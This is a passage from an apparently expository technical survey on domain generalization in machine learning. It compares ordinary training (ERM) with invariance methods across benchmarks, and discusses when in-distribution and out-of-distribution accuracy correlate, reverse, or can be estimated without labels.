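Two benchmarks from 2026 repeat the comparison on other kinds of data. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran over 410,000 experiments with networks that use a phone's motion sensors to recognize activities such as sitting, walking or climbing stairs. The new domain is either a different dataset or a different position of the phone on the body, for example the shin instead of the waist.

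Zhu and colleagues tested twelve alternatives to the ordinary training objective (ERM), including CORAL and Group DRO. None was significantly better than ERM on average in either setting, and several were significantly worse across datasets. The closest rival was ERM++, a refined form of ERM that trains the last layer first, controls fine-tuning more closely and averages the network's weights over training. Its developers, whom Zhu and colleagues quote, report that it outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. On the phone data, its 0.8-point lead across datasets was not significant.

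Larger gains came from changing several parts of the training process together. The best combination raised accuracy from about 67.6% to 70.5% across datasets, and another raised it from about 47.6% to 52.5% across body positions. Napoli and Borin ranked 260 combinations by their accuracy on the test domains, so luck probably inflated the top combinations' gains somewhat. But the ten best combinations across datasets all included a layer that adjusts its filters to each input, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

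Model selection limited these gains. The ten best combinations that changed the objective, starting weights and architecture gained an average of 2.0 points across body positions when checkpoints were selected by validation on the training domains, and 7.6 points when they were selected on the test domain. Across datasets, the average gains were 2.3 and 4.3 points. The test-domain figures are optimistic because the best of 100 checkpoints is selected on the same data used to score it. Even so, training seems to produce good checkpoints that the usual validation misses.

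The second benchmark, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, covers networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks, selected them on the training domains, and call the gains of specialized methods over ERM marginal. Their own results are more favourable than that:

| Task | ERM | Best specialized method |
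|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and audio | 59.8% | 64.9% |
| Kitchen actions, audio and motion | 57.3% | 63.0% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons, all inputs | 67.9% | 71.4% |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% |
| Sentiment, video, audio and text | 65.6% | 66.6% |

Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results overstates the performance a developer could expect. The rankings also vary between tasks. The method that ranked first at recognizing kitchen actions from video and audio ranked last on motor faults, below ERM.

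Three methods beat ERM in average accuracy in all ten main comparisons, though. MOOSA, which has the network reconstruct one kind of input from another as an extra training task, led by 1 to 8 points. CMRF, which looks for solutions where small changes to the network's internal features barely affect the loss, led by about 0.4 to 5 points. JAT, which trains features so that a second network can't tell the domains apart, led by about 0.5 to 4 points. The comparisons share data, so they are not independent, and each rests on three runs. But JAT's result is evidence that training for invariance can help when the input has several parts. Dong and colleagues did not test IRM, CORAL or Group DRO.

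### How much of the progress is pretraining

Scores on DomainBed have risen substantially since 2020, mostly for methods that start from CLIP. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) examined whether the methods themselves had improved or only the pretrained networks they start from.

Before any fine-tuning, they gave each test image an alignment score, which is the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for the image and its features for a caption with the correct class, such as "a photo of a dog". They discarded images scoring below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text. They then split the rest at 0.21. The table gives average accuracy on five DomainBed datasets, and the last column covers the original, unsplit data.

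| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Trained on the test domain as well | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

MIRO keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network. CLIPood does something similar and also averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. Both beat ERM by more than 12 points overall, but CLIP without fine-tuning already beats ERM by 6 points, so about half of their lead only makes up for damage done by ordinary fine-tuning. On PACS, CLIPood scores 96.8%, which is no better than the 97.0% of CLIP without fine-tuning.

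Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit what the network learned in pretraining. The poorly aligned images also tend to contain smaller objects, which makes them harder regardless of alignment. Even a network trained on the test domain loses 15 points on them, compared with 28 for CLIPood, so difficulty may account for roughly half of CLIPood's drop.

The conclusion also fits some datasets better than others. On the wildlife photographs, CLIP gets 33.2% without fine-tuning, ERM gets 39.0% and CLIPood gets 58.5%, so fine-tuning on other cameras helped. A network also trained on the test cameras reaches 92.4%, so there is far more room for improvement than on PACS.

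Lyou, Choi and colleagues report much larger gains in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (July 2026). They use a language model to turn each class name into a fixed vector, then train the image network to map every picture of that class close to that vector. Another term in the loss pulls the pictures of each class together to remove differences in style. With CLIP as the starting network, average accuracy on the same five datasets is 86.3%, compared with 79.2% for the best earlier method.

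With a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet, the average is 75.4%, compared with 68.3% for the best earlier methods. ERM averaged 63.8% on these datasets in the first DomainBed study, also with a ResNet-50. At least one method therefore now beats ERM by more than a point on this benchmark.

CLIP's own knowledge explains only part of the gain. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four styles, class names encoded by a language model that never saw images worked as well as CLIP's text, and even random targets gave 76.6% accuracy, against 74.4% for the best earlier method. On DomainNet, which has many classes, random targets gave only 36.4%, against 58.3% with CLIP's text. Lyou and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data may contain images like those in the test domains, which makes the true gain hard to measure. Their method also does not use domain labels, so its success is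 not evidence that comparing domains helps.

Papers on methods that compare domains still report smaller advances. In *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, Chen and Seghouane (2026) look for directions in which the features vary in all training domains, and describe their results on four DomainBed datasets as competitive.

### Why comparing domains has helped so little

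Networks that are also trained on the test domain score far higher than ERM, by 21 points in the CLIP experiments of Teterwak and colleagues, so invariance methods have room to improve on ERM. The reason they improve on it so little must lie in the methods, the data or the way researchers select models.

Zhu and colleagues point out that the shift in most image benchmarks is mainly a covariate shift, and that one classifier can be right in every domain. They prove that in this case, knowing the domain can't lower the smallest achievable error. It can under posterior drift, their term for a strong form of concept shift in which the best answer for the same input depends on the domain.

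Suppose two groups of readers are equally common, and 90% of one group but only 10% of the other read a sentence as positive. Giving a classifier the reader's group as well as the sentence lowers its error rate from 50% to 10%, a gain of 40 points. Their theorem guarantees a gain of at least γ·ε/2, where γ is the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels and ε is the probability that the best answers for two randomly drawn groups differ. In this example γ is 0.8 and ε is 0.5, so the guaranteed gain is 20 points.

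To test this, they gave the network a description of the domain along with each input. On product reviews, adding other reviews by the same person raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%. On PACS, a large CLIP network scored 98.6% with or without a description of the style. On sentences that different people had rated for sentiment, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 90.5% when the network received the rater's demographic profile. IRM, CORAL and Group DRO, which use domain labels in training but not at test time, scored between 48.1% and 49.1% on this task.

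The theory explains why domain labels add nothing to an ideal classifier for PACS, but it does not show that ERM will find that classifier when trained on three styles. With limited data, a method that compares domains could still help find it.

Poor model selection explains the result on Colored MNIST and probably hides some of the gains on phone data. It explains less on WILDS, where Koh and colleagues selected models on new domains and the invariance methods still did worse than ordinary training. In DomainBed, selecting models on the test domain also did not put IRM ahead of ordinary training on the other six datasets.

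A shortage of domains could plausibly explain IRM's results on DomainBed, where each dataset has between three and six domains, far fewer than IRM's theoretical guarantees would require. But IRM did no better on WILDS, which includes one dataset with 323 cameras as domains and another with 8,421 code repositories. Having very many domains can also leave too few examples in each. The molecule task has 437,929 molecules in 120,084 domains, an average of fewer than four per domain, which is too few to estimate a covariance matrix or a reliable gradient. This may be why CORAL and IRM did so badly on it.

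Weak optimization almost certainly contributed to IRM's worst scores. Since IRM without its penalty is ERM, a search that included small enough penalty weights should have found a network about as good as ERM's. IRM scored 8.2% on the cell images and ERM scored 29.9%, which suggests that the penalty stopped the network from learning the task. Better tuning would probably raise IRM's scores to ERM's level, but not necessarily above it.

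Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, offer a way to locate the failure. They split a network into its features and its last layer, and measure four error rates:

1. The error on the training domains.
2. The error on the test domains after fitting the best possible last layer to them.
3. The error on the test domains with the best last layer for the training and test domains together.
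4. The actual error on the test domains.

Suppose these are 2%, 5%, 9% and 25%. The features then separate the classes well even in the new domains, and a last layer exists that works almost everywhere. Most of the error, 16 of the 25 points, occurs because training on the old domains produced a different last layer. If the second figure were 20%, the features would be the main source of error.

The largest source of error varied with the method, the dataset, the strength of the penalty and the length of training. On Colored MNIST, most methods made the features alike across the training domains but not in the test domain. On the tumour-detection dataset Camelyon17, the features became more alike across all hospitals but less useful for the new one. Galstyan and colleagues improved accuracy substantially by keeping the features fixed and changing only the last layer, even with the simplest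 algorithms. Rosenfeld and colleagues likewise found that ERM's features supported a much better classifier than the one ERM had learned. CORAL and related methods work by changing the features, which may already be good enough on such datasets.

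## Cases where the relation breaks or reverses

Invariance methods should help most where higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy comes with lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, because ordinary training (ERM) then favours models that do worse OOD. Miller and colleagues found some shifts without a clear linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy, such as the one in the tumour-detection dataset Camelyon17. Later studies looked for shifts where the correlation is negative, and a few found them by comparing a wider range of models or splitting the OOD data into smaller groups.

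### Five patterns

*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi et al., 2022) compares ID and OOD accuracy on 172 ID/OOD pairs formed from 36 image datasets. It covers over 31,000 networks of nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on either a full dataset or only 10 or 100 images per class. The plots of ID against OOD accuracy had four typical shapes, the first four in the table. The fifth comes from *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh et al., 2022, revised 2023).

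| Pattern | Example | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | From clip art to sketches | The shift is mild, and what helps on the old data also helps on the new |
| Vertical | From sketches to photos | Many solutions fit the old data equally well, but only some work on the new |
| Flat and low | From infographics to quick drawings | Almost nothing the networks learn carries over |
| No trend | From one wildlife camera location to another | As for the vertical pattern, but the networks also differ in ID accuracy |
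| Falling | From one group of hospitals to another | Some features that help on the old data mislead on the new |

The vertical and trendless patterns are signs of underspecification, meaning the training data do not determine which of several useful features a network should rely on. Teney and colleagues attribute the falling pattern to misspecification, where minimizing the training loss lowers OOD accuracy.

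Wenzel and colleagues found that the ranking of networks was largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. This is evidence against another possible explanation for a vertical pattern, that the ID test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If that were the cause, the same networks should do best on every new dataset.

One study never observed OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose. The researchers accept that such trade-offs may exist, but suspect that they are uncommon in test sets that were not chosen adversarially. Among the measures available from a single dataset, ID accuracy was the best predictor of OOD accuracy, though accuracy on a different OOD dataset was a better predictor still.

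The relation between ID and OOD error is clearer in averages over many datasets than in the separate plots. DeiT, a type of vision transformer, had the lowest average error both ID (10.1%) and OOD (36.4%), and DenseNet-169 had the highest on both (14.5% and 44.3%). Picking an architecture by its ID accuracy will therefore work fairly well on average, but may work badly on a particular shift.

### Falling patterns on Camelyon17

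Teney and colleagues studied Camelyon17 most closely. They started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's developers had trained from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each network with ERM, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models.

In separate plots of the ten networks, the versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy in nearly every case. The differences in ID accuracy were small, though, and some of the patterns were visible only in enlarged plots.

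To cover a wider range, they also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for being alike:

minimize classification loss + λ · Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ

The sum runs over all training images and all pairs of last layers. The gradient ∇gᵢ measures how much layer i's highest class score would change if each input feature changed slightly. If two layers respond to the same features in the same way, the product of their gradients is large and positive, so the penalty pushes them towards different features. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 because this value produced a wide range of ID accuracies.

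The resulting 24,000 models clearly showed OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose. For some networks, the two also improved together up to a peak in OOD accuracy, beyond which models with higher ID accuracy were less accurate at the new hospital.

Nobody would normally train a tumour detector with this penalty, so the 24,000 models mainly show which solutions are possible. The evidence about ordinary practice comes from the 1,000 ERM models, where the effect has the same direction but is much smaller. In both sets, only the last layer varies. Teney and colleagues did not apply the penalty to whole networks, which would take far more computing power.

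They then ran tests on five other datasets without the penalty. They trained models with ERM and several common alternatives, such as balancing the classes, and recorded both scores after every epoch.

| Task | OOD score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Subject category of research papers | Accuracy in other years | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | Accuracy in the worst group | Clear trade-off |
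| Toxic comments | Accuracy in the worst group | Trade-off with full fine-tuning, almost none when training only the last layer |
| Yearbook portraits | Accuracy in other years | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital readmission | Accuracy in other years | Mostly rising |

Teney and colleagues count the first four as cases of inverse correlation, which is generous because the yearbook plot mostly rises. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset where waterbirds usually appear on water backgrounds. For Waterbirds and the toxic comments, the OOD score is accuracy in the worst group. A model can often raise that score by giving up some accuracy on larger groups, so a trade-off with average accuracy is less surprising there. The research papers are the best example of a clear reversal under a natural shift, since the only change is when people wrote them.

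Teney and colleagues cite an earlier study in which methods with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy on three benchmarks for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The same study found a positive relation for question answering, where the shifts were milder.

### How the choice of models can hide a reversal

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared models that were too similar to reveal cases where out-of-distribution performance falls as in-distribution performance rises. Different architectures often learn similar solutions, so testing many of them does not guarantee much variety. On Camelyon17, the inverse relation also appears within a single network as training continues, and differences between networks can hide it.

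To demonstrate this, they replotted their ERM models, keeping only the versions trained for ten epochs and combining all ten networks in one plot. The downward trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

A trend within each network can reverse when results from different networks are pooled. In a hypothetical example, two versions of network A have ID accuracies of 93% and 94% and OOD accuracies of 80% and 78%. Two versions of network B have ID accuracies of 97% and 98% and OOD accuracies of 88% and 86%. Within each network, OOD accuracy falls by two points when ID accuracy rises by one, but a line fitted to all four points slopes upward.

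Selecting models by ID accuracy causes a similar problem because it removes models that trade ID accuracy for OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues criticize the 2023 benchmark Spawrious for this. Its developers tuned every method for ID accuracy, obtained ID scores of 98% to 99%, and reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. With so little variation in ID accuracy, a correlation would have been very hard to detect. Wenzel and colleagues also narrowed their range somewhat by choosing in advance four training settings that included the best performers for each architecture.

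The criticism is convincing for Camelyon17. It applies less to the close linear fits on CIFAR-10, because Miller and colleagues included weak models, partly trained networks and very different learning methods. Even there, a small reversal among the best models would hardly affect a line fitted to hundreds of models over a wide range of accuracy, but it could matter to developers, who usually choose among the best models.

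### A linear example

Teney and colleagues also show how a trade-off can arise in linear regression. In the simplest case, there is one stable feature, x₁, and one spurious feature, x₂:

y = x₁ + noise

x₂ = y + α · noise

The relation between x₁ and y is the same in the old and new data, but α, which sets how noisy x₂ is, changes. Suppose x₁ and both noise terms have variance 1, and α is 1 in the old data and 3 in the new.

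A model that uses only x₁ predicts y = x₁ and has a mean squared error of 1 on both datasets. With both features, the model that best fits the old data predicts 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂. Its error is (1 + α²)/4, which is 0.5 on the old (ID) data and 2.5 on the new (OOD) data. Adding the spurious feature x₂ therefore halves the ID error but multiplies the OOD error by 2.5.

In this example, the spurious feature is harmful only if α² is greater than 3 in the new data. If α² rises from 1 to 2, the model with both features has an error of 0.75 and is still the better choice.

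Teney and colleagues prove that, for any number of features, adding a spurious feature always lowers the ID loss, and that it raises the OOD loss if the feature's noise changes enough. The theorem shows that a trade-off can occur without anything unusual in the model or training method, but it doesn't establish how often real shifts are large enough to cause one.

### Whether the benchmarks test for spurious correlations

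*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* draws a conclusion about the benchmarks themselves. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A benchmark can test whether models rely on spurious correlations only if relying on them lowers OOD accuracy.
2. On a benchmark where it does, accuracy on the line disappears.
3. Most of the leading benchmarks still show accuracy on the line.
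4. Therefore, most of them do not test the ability that invariance methods are supposed to provide.

If the argument is right, ERM's strong record on DomainBed and WILDS is not good evidence against invariance methods, because using every available correlation worked well on most of their datasets.

The first premise is close to a definition, but we still need to explain when a spurious correlation becomes harmful. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) gives one condition: the non-causal correlation must either reverse in the new data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

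A small calculation shows why a slight weakening is not enough. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and two features each have variance 1. The stable feature has mean y in all data. The spurious feature has mean y in the old data and m·y in the new data. A classifier adds the stable feature to w times the spurious one and predicts the sign of the sum. Its accuracy on the new data is Φ((1 + w·m)/√(1 + w²)), and setting m to 1 gives its accuracy on the old data.

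| Weight on the spurious feature | Old data | New data, m = 0.8 | New data, m = 0 | New data, m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

When m is 0.8, the classifiers that use the spurious feature lose some accuracy but still outperform the one that ignores it, and the ranking is the same as on the old data. A benchmark with this shift would give an invariance method a higher score if it failed to stop the classifier from using the spurious feature. The ranking reverses when m is 0 or −1.

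The second premise depends on which models researchers plot. The reversal in the table appears because the classifiers give the spurious feature different weights. Suppose they all gave it a weight of 0.5 and differed only in how much random noise they added to their totals. With m = 0, each classifier's OOD accuracy would then be exactly two thirds of its ID accuracy on the probit scale, so the points would lie on a rising line. Yet dropping the spurious feature would raise the best classifier's OOD accuracy from 81.4% to 84.1%. A rising line therefore can't show that a benchmark is unsuitable unless the plotted models differ in how much they rely on spurious features, and Teney and colleagues found that kind of variety lacking.

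For the third premise, the researchers audited image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Many of them showed accuracy on the line, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). The paper lists the few datasets that pass and recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can change a correlation abruptly. Colored MNIST passes by construction because its colours are reversed.

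Stanford HAI also reports that the team found spurious correlations to be a concern in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. This fits the WILDS results, where CivilComments was the only task on which IRM, CORAL and Group DRO all beat ERM, though their gains may have come mainly from resampling.

The article gives the example of chest X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network can learn to recognize the tube instead of the collapse. It would then do well on patients who have already been treated but could miss the condition in those who have not. If the new hospital's data contain the same mix of treated and untreated patients, the network will still score well there.

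The benchmarks may also have neglected correlation shift, as in Colored MNIST, because researchers were more interested in diversity shift, such as a new artistic style. *OoD Bench* (2022), which distinguishes the two, notes that research had concentrated on datasets dominated by diversity shift.

Unsuitable benchmarks can't fully explain the poor results of invariance methods, though. Teney and colleagues found falling patterns on Camelyon17, yet IRM and CORAL both scored below ERM there, although the scores varied considerably between runs. Even on a suitable benchmark, the advantage can be small. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested a version of Colored MNIST and measured OOD accuracy with two sizes of training set:

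| Method | 500 training examples | 2,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| Training on greyscale images | 82.0% | 93.0% |

IRM did slightly better than ERM both times, but removing the colour by hand helped much more. With more data, all the methods also performed more similarly. The paper argues that spurious signals are easier to remove when they are simple and change strongly, like colour, than when they are complex and change subtly, as it suggests they do in DomainBed.

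### Reversals hidden in the average

A benchmark can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many examples on which better ID accuracy goes with worse performance. Suppose three models have rising ID accuracy, and the OOD data contain two kinds of case:

| Model | 70% of OOD cases | Other 30% | All OOD cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 75% | 50% | 67.5% |
| C | 90% | 40% | 75% |

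Overall OOD accuracy rises by 7.5 points at each step, but accuracy for the smaller group falls from 60% to 40%. The model with the highest overall OOD accuracy is therefore the worst choice for that group.

In their study of aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to find such groups in real benchmarks. They first trained many models on the same ID data and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. They then searched for a set of S examples on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy. Trying every set is impossible, so they gave each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and used gradient descent to solve:

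minimize correlation(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ · (S − Σ sⱼ)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to the intended number of examples. Both accuracies are on the probit scale.

Models trained on wildlife photos from three camera locations in the Terra Incognita dataset were tested on photos from a fourth. Across models, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89 on all the photos from the fourth location but −0.77 on a selected subset of about 1,000 (16%). The selected photos included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, whereas those left out included centred bobcats in daylight.

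The most striking result came from models trained on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether a patient had any of a set of conditions, then tested on a fifth, OOD collection. The correlation was 0.86 across the whole fifth collection but −0.60 on a selected 55,000 images, 77% of the collection.

The table gives the largest subset in each dataset for which the correlation was below about −0.3.

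| Dataset | All OOD examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in four styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

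Accuracy can fall on 77% of the X-rays and still rise on the whole set if it rises enough on the rest. Suppose three models score 70%, 69% and 68% on 77% of a dataset and 50%, 65% and 80% on the other 23%. Their overall scores are 65.4%, 68.1% and 70.8%. A correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, regardless of how much they move, so a correlation of −0.60 on most of the X-rays doesn't imply that the better models were much worse on them.

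The overall relation in these datasets was also looser than in the best-known examples of accuracy on the line. Their correlations of 0.89 and 0.86 correspond to R² values of about 0.79 and 0.74, whereas R² was above 0.99 for the repeated versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Salaudeen and colleagues count any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line. Their results do not show that similar subsets exist in the repeated versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, Teney and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gal Kaplun and colleagues that found a subset of CIFAR images, CIFAR-10-Neg, on which networks with higher ID accuracy did worse.

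### Whether a search will always find such a subset

A search over thousands of examples could produce a negative correlation by chance. The weaker models will happen to get some photos right that the stronger models got wrong, and the search would select those photos.

To check whether the negative correlations were a product of chance, Salaudeen and colleagues used one group of models to select the examples and a separate group to measure the correlations. Chance successes in the first group should not recur in the second, so the negative correlations measured there are good evidence of a real pattern.

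The models in the two groups could still make the same accidental mistakes if they had similar designs. For the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with different architecture families in each group, such as ResNets in one and vision transformers in the other. The correlation's strength changed, but the conclusion stayed the same. Using the models' ranks instead of their exact accuracies also made little difference, so the result was not due to a few unusual models.

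They compared the selected subsets with three other ways of choosing examples:

- **Random examples** kept a strong positive correlation, so taking a smaller sample does not cause the reversal.
- **The examples that models most often got wrong** had a correlation near zero. Difficulty alone therefore does not produce a strong negative correlation.
- **The examples least like the ID data**, according to CLIP's features, often had a positive correlation.

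The search was also less successful on PACS, where it found a correlation below −0.3 for only about 250 images, and the correlation was already close to zero when the search had to select 60% of the images. This limit suggests that the method cannot always create a reversal.

Even with the controls, the search and the final test use the same OOD examples, though they use different models. The results therefore show that the pattern holds for new models on those examples, but they don't show that anyone could predict which new patients or photos will belong to the affected group.

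The cause of the reversal is also uncertain. A spurious correlation would produce it, but wrong labels could too, because a more accurate model disagrees with wrong labels more often. Wrong labels might account for much of a small subset such as the one in PACS. They are less likely to account for 77% of the X-rays, though differences in how hospitals apply the labels could have a similar effect.

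Patient records provide some evidence that the selected X-rays form a meaningful group. The selected set differed from the full collection in patients' sex and race, and in the rates of medical devices and certain pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs). These differences are consistent with models using medical devices as a shortcut, but don't prove it. Most of the other datasets have no comparable records, and attempts to describe their subsets with language models gave inconsistent results.

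Some researchers may not consider a correlation spurious if it helps on the whole OOD dataset. That view is reasonable if they care only about average accuracy and expect the same mix of cases. But the model with the best average can be the worst available for a particular group of patients, and the average becomes misleading if that group grows.

### Wrong labels in the training data

Label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data, can also reverse the relation. Sanyal and colleagues tested this on a satellite image dataset where they made the region partly predictive of the label. They trained more than 400 networks, some on correct labels and some on labels that each had a 50% chance of being corrupted.

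When the networks fitted all the training labels, ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated for clean data and negatively correlated for noisy data. When networks trained on the noisy data did not fit every label, for example because training stopped early, the correlation was positive but weaker than for clean data. A similar experiment on Colored MNIST gave a positive correlation at low levels of label noise and a negative one at higher levels.

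This happens because the real signal points to the right label, so a network has to use irrelevant details of an example to memorize a wrong one. These details do little harm on ID data, where they vary around the same average as in training, but a shift can move many of them in a harmful direction at once.

Sanyal and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses k irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ measure how strongly the average shift works against those weights, let σ measure how much the shift varies, and let C be the highest score that any ID example gets. If C is at most τ·γ·k, then for an example that the classifier labels as positive:

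Probability(the shift changes the answer) ≥ 1 − exp(−Γ), where Γ = k·(τ·γ − C/k)²/(2σ²M²)

For instance, suppose τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 10. With 20 irrelevant features, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. With 40, the shift changes at least 71% of the positive answers, and with 100, it changes more than 99.9%.

The formula also helps explain why more data can lower OOD accuracy when some labels are wrong. A larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels has more of them to memorize, so the classifier uses more irrelevant features. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, ID accuracy rose as the dataset grew, whether or not the labels contained errors. OOD accuracy rose with clean labels but fell with noisy ones.

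Most curated datasets have a label error rate far below 50%, and the reversal on satellite images occurred only when networks fit every wrong label. The result is therefore more relevant to small, noisy datasets used for many training epochs than to very large ones used for only one or two. On the satellite images, a spurious correlation without label noise did not reverse the relation.

Label noise may also affect how ERM compares with other domain generalization algorithms. *Understanding Domain Generalization* finds that wrong labels make ERM rely more on spurious correlations, and that they affected the other algorithms less in synthetic experiments. This could be one reason IRM did so well on the original Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are wrong.

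### Misleading cues in vision-language models

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, learn from far more varied data than the networks in most of these studies, but they also rely on misleading cues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 examples from existing tests. In one, a person with ski poles is walking, but the poles lead a model to answer that the person is skiing.

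The questions came from a pool of 11,225 that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers looked for errors that a misleading cue could explain, which left 194 questions. Each was tested on ten generated images with the cue and ten without it, and was kept only if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models.

The table gives results for five of the 15 models they tested. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

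| Model | Original images with the cue | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 21.0% | 24.6% | 64.0% |

The scores on the original images are partly a result of selection, since GPT-4o had already got all of those questions wrong. The generated images give a fairer comparison, although three of the models were also used to select those questions. Even on these images, every model scored at least 30 points lower than on ordinary questions.

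This is a large loss of accuracy, but not a reversal. Across all 15 models, the published scores on ordinary questions and on the generated images correlate at about 0.79, so models that scored higher on ordinary questions were usually better at resisting the cues. Salaudeen and colleagues obtained a similar result when they tested vision-language models on the examples OODSelect had chosen. The correlation between accuracy on the ID data and on those examples was positive for every dataset they report, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against treating this as proof of robustness, because the models may have seen the test images in training, or both sets of images may be OOD for the models.

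Yang and colleagues found a trade-off when they trained a model to resist misleading cues. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated images from some of the examples and tested it on original images with other cues. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so it had learned something more general than how to avoid the cues in its training images. However, its overall performance on other questions fell by about 14%, which suggests that some of the shortcuts had been useful.

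Warning a model in the prompt about misleading cues produced a smaller gain in accuracy but also a smaller loss. With such a warning, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42.9% to 58.1% on the generated images and fell from 80.5% to 78.6% on ordinary questions.

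## Estimating accuracy on shifted data without labels

Fitting the line that relates ID to OOD accuracy requires labelled examples from the new distribution. A hospital considering a tumour detector trained elsewhere usually has many slides of its own but few expert labels for them. Several methods therefore try to estimate OOD accuracy from the trained network, labelled ID data and unlabelled OOD data.

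### Why every method needs an assumption

Unlabelled data show how the inputs have changed, but not how their labels have. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that this makes estimating accuracy on shifted data impossible in general. For an arbitrary classifier, the data determine OOD accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between inputs and labels. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier for the new data.

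Suppose a classifier diagnoses influenza whenever a patient has a fever. In the old data, half of the patients have influenza. Of these, 90% have a fever, compared with 30% of the other patients, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. In the new data, the share of patients with a fever has risen from 60% to 84%. At least two explanations fit:

- **Label shift:** 90% of patients now have influenza, and fever is as common as before both among those who have it and among those who don't. Accuracy rises to 88%.
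- **Covariate shift:** fever has become more common, but a patient with a fever is still 75% likely to have influenza, and one without a fever 12.5% likely. Accuracy falls to 77%.

The temperatures alone can't show which explanation is right. If the relation between fever and influenza may also have changed, any accuracy from 0% to 100% is possible.

A developer who knows the shift is a covariate shift can use importance weighting, which weights the old examples so that their inputs match the distribution of the new ones. Here, patients with a fever get a weight of 84/60, or 1.4, and the others get 16/40, or 0.4. The weighted accuracy on the old data is 77%, which is the correct estimate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that most research on performance estimation still relies on strong assumptions about the source of the shift.

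### Agreement on the line

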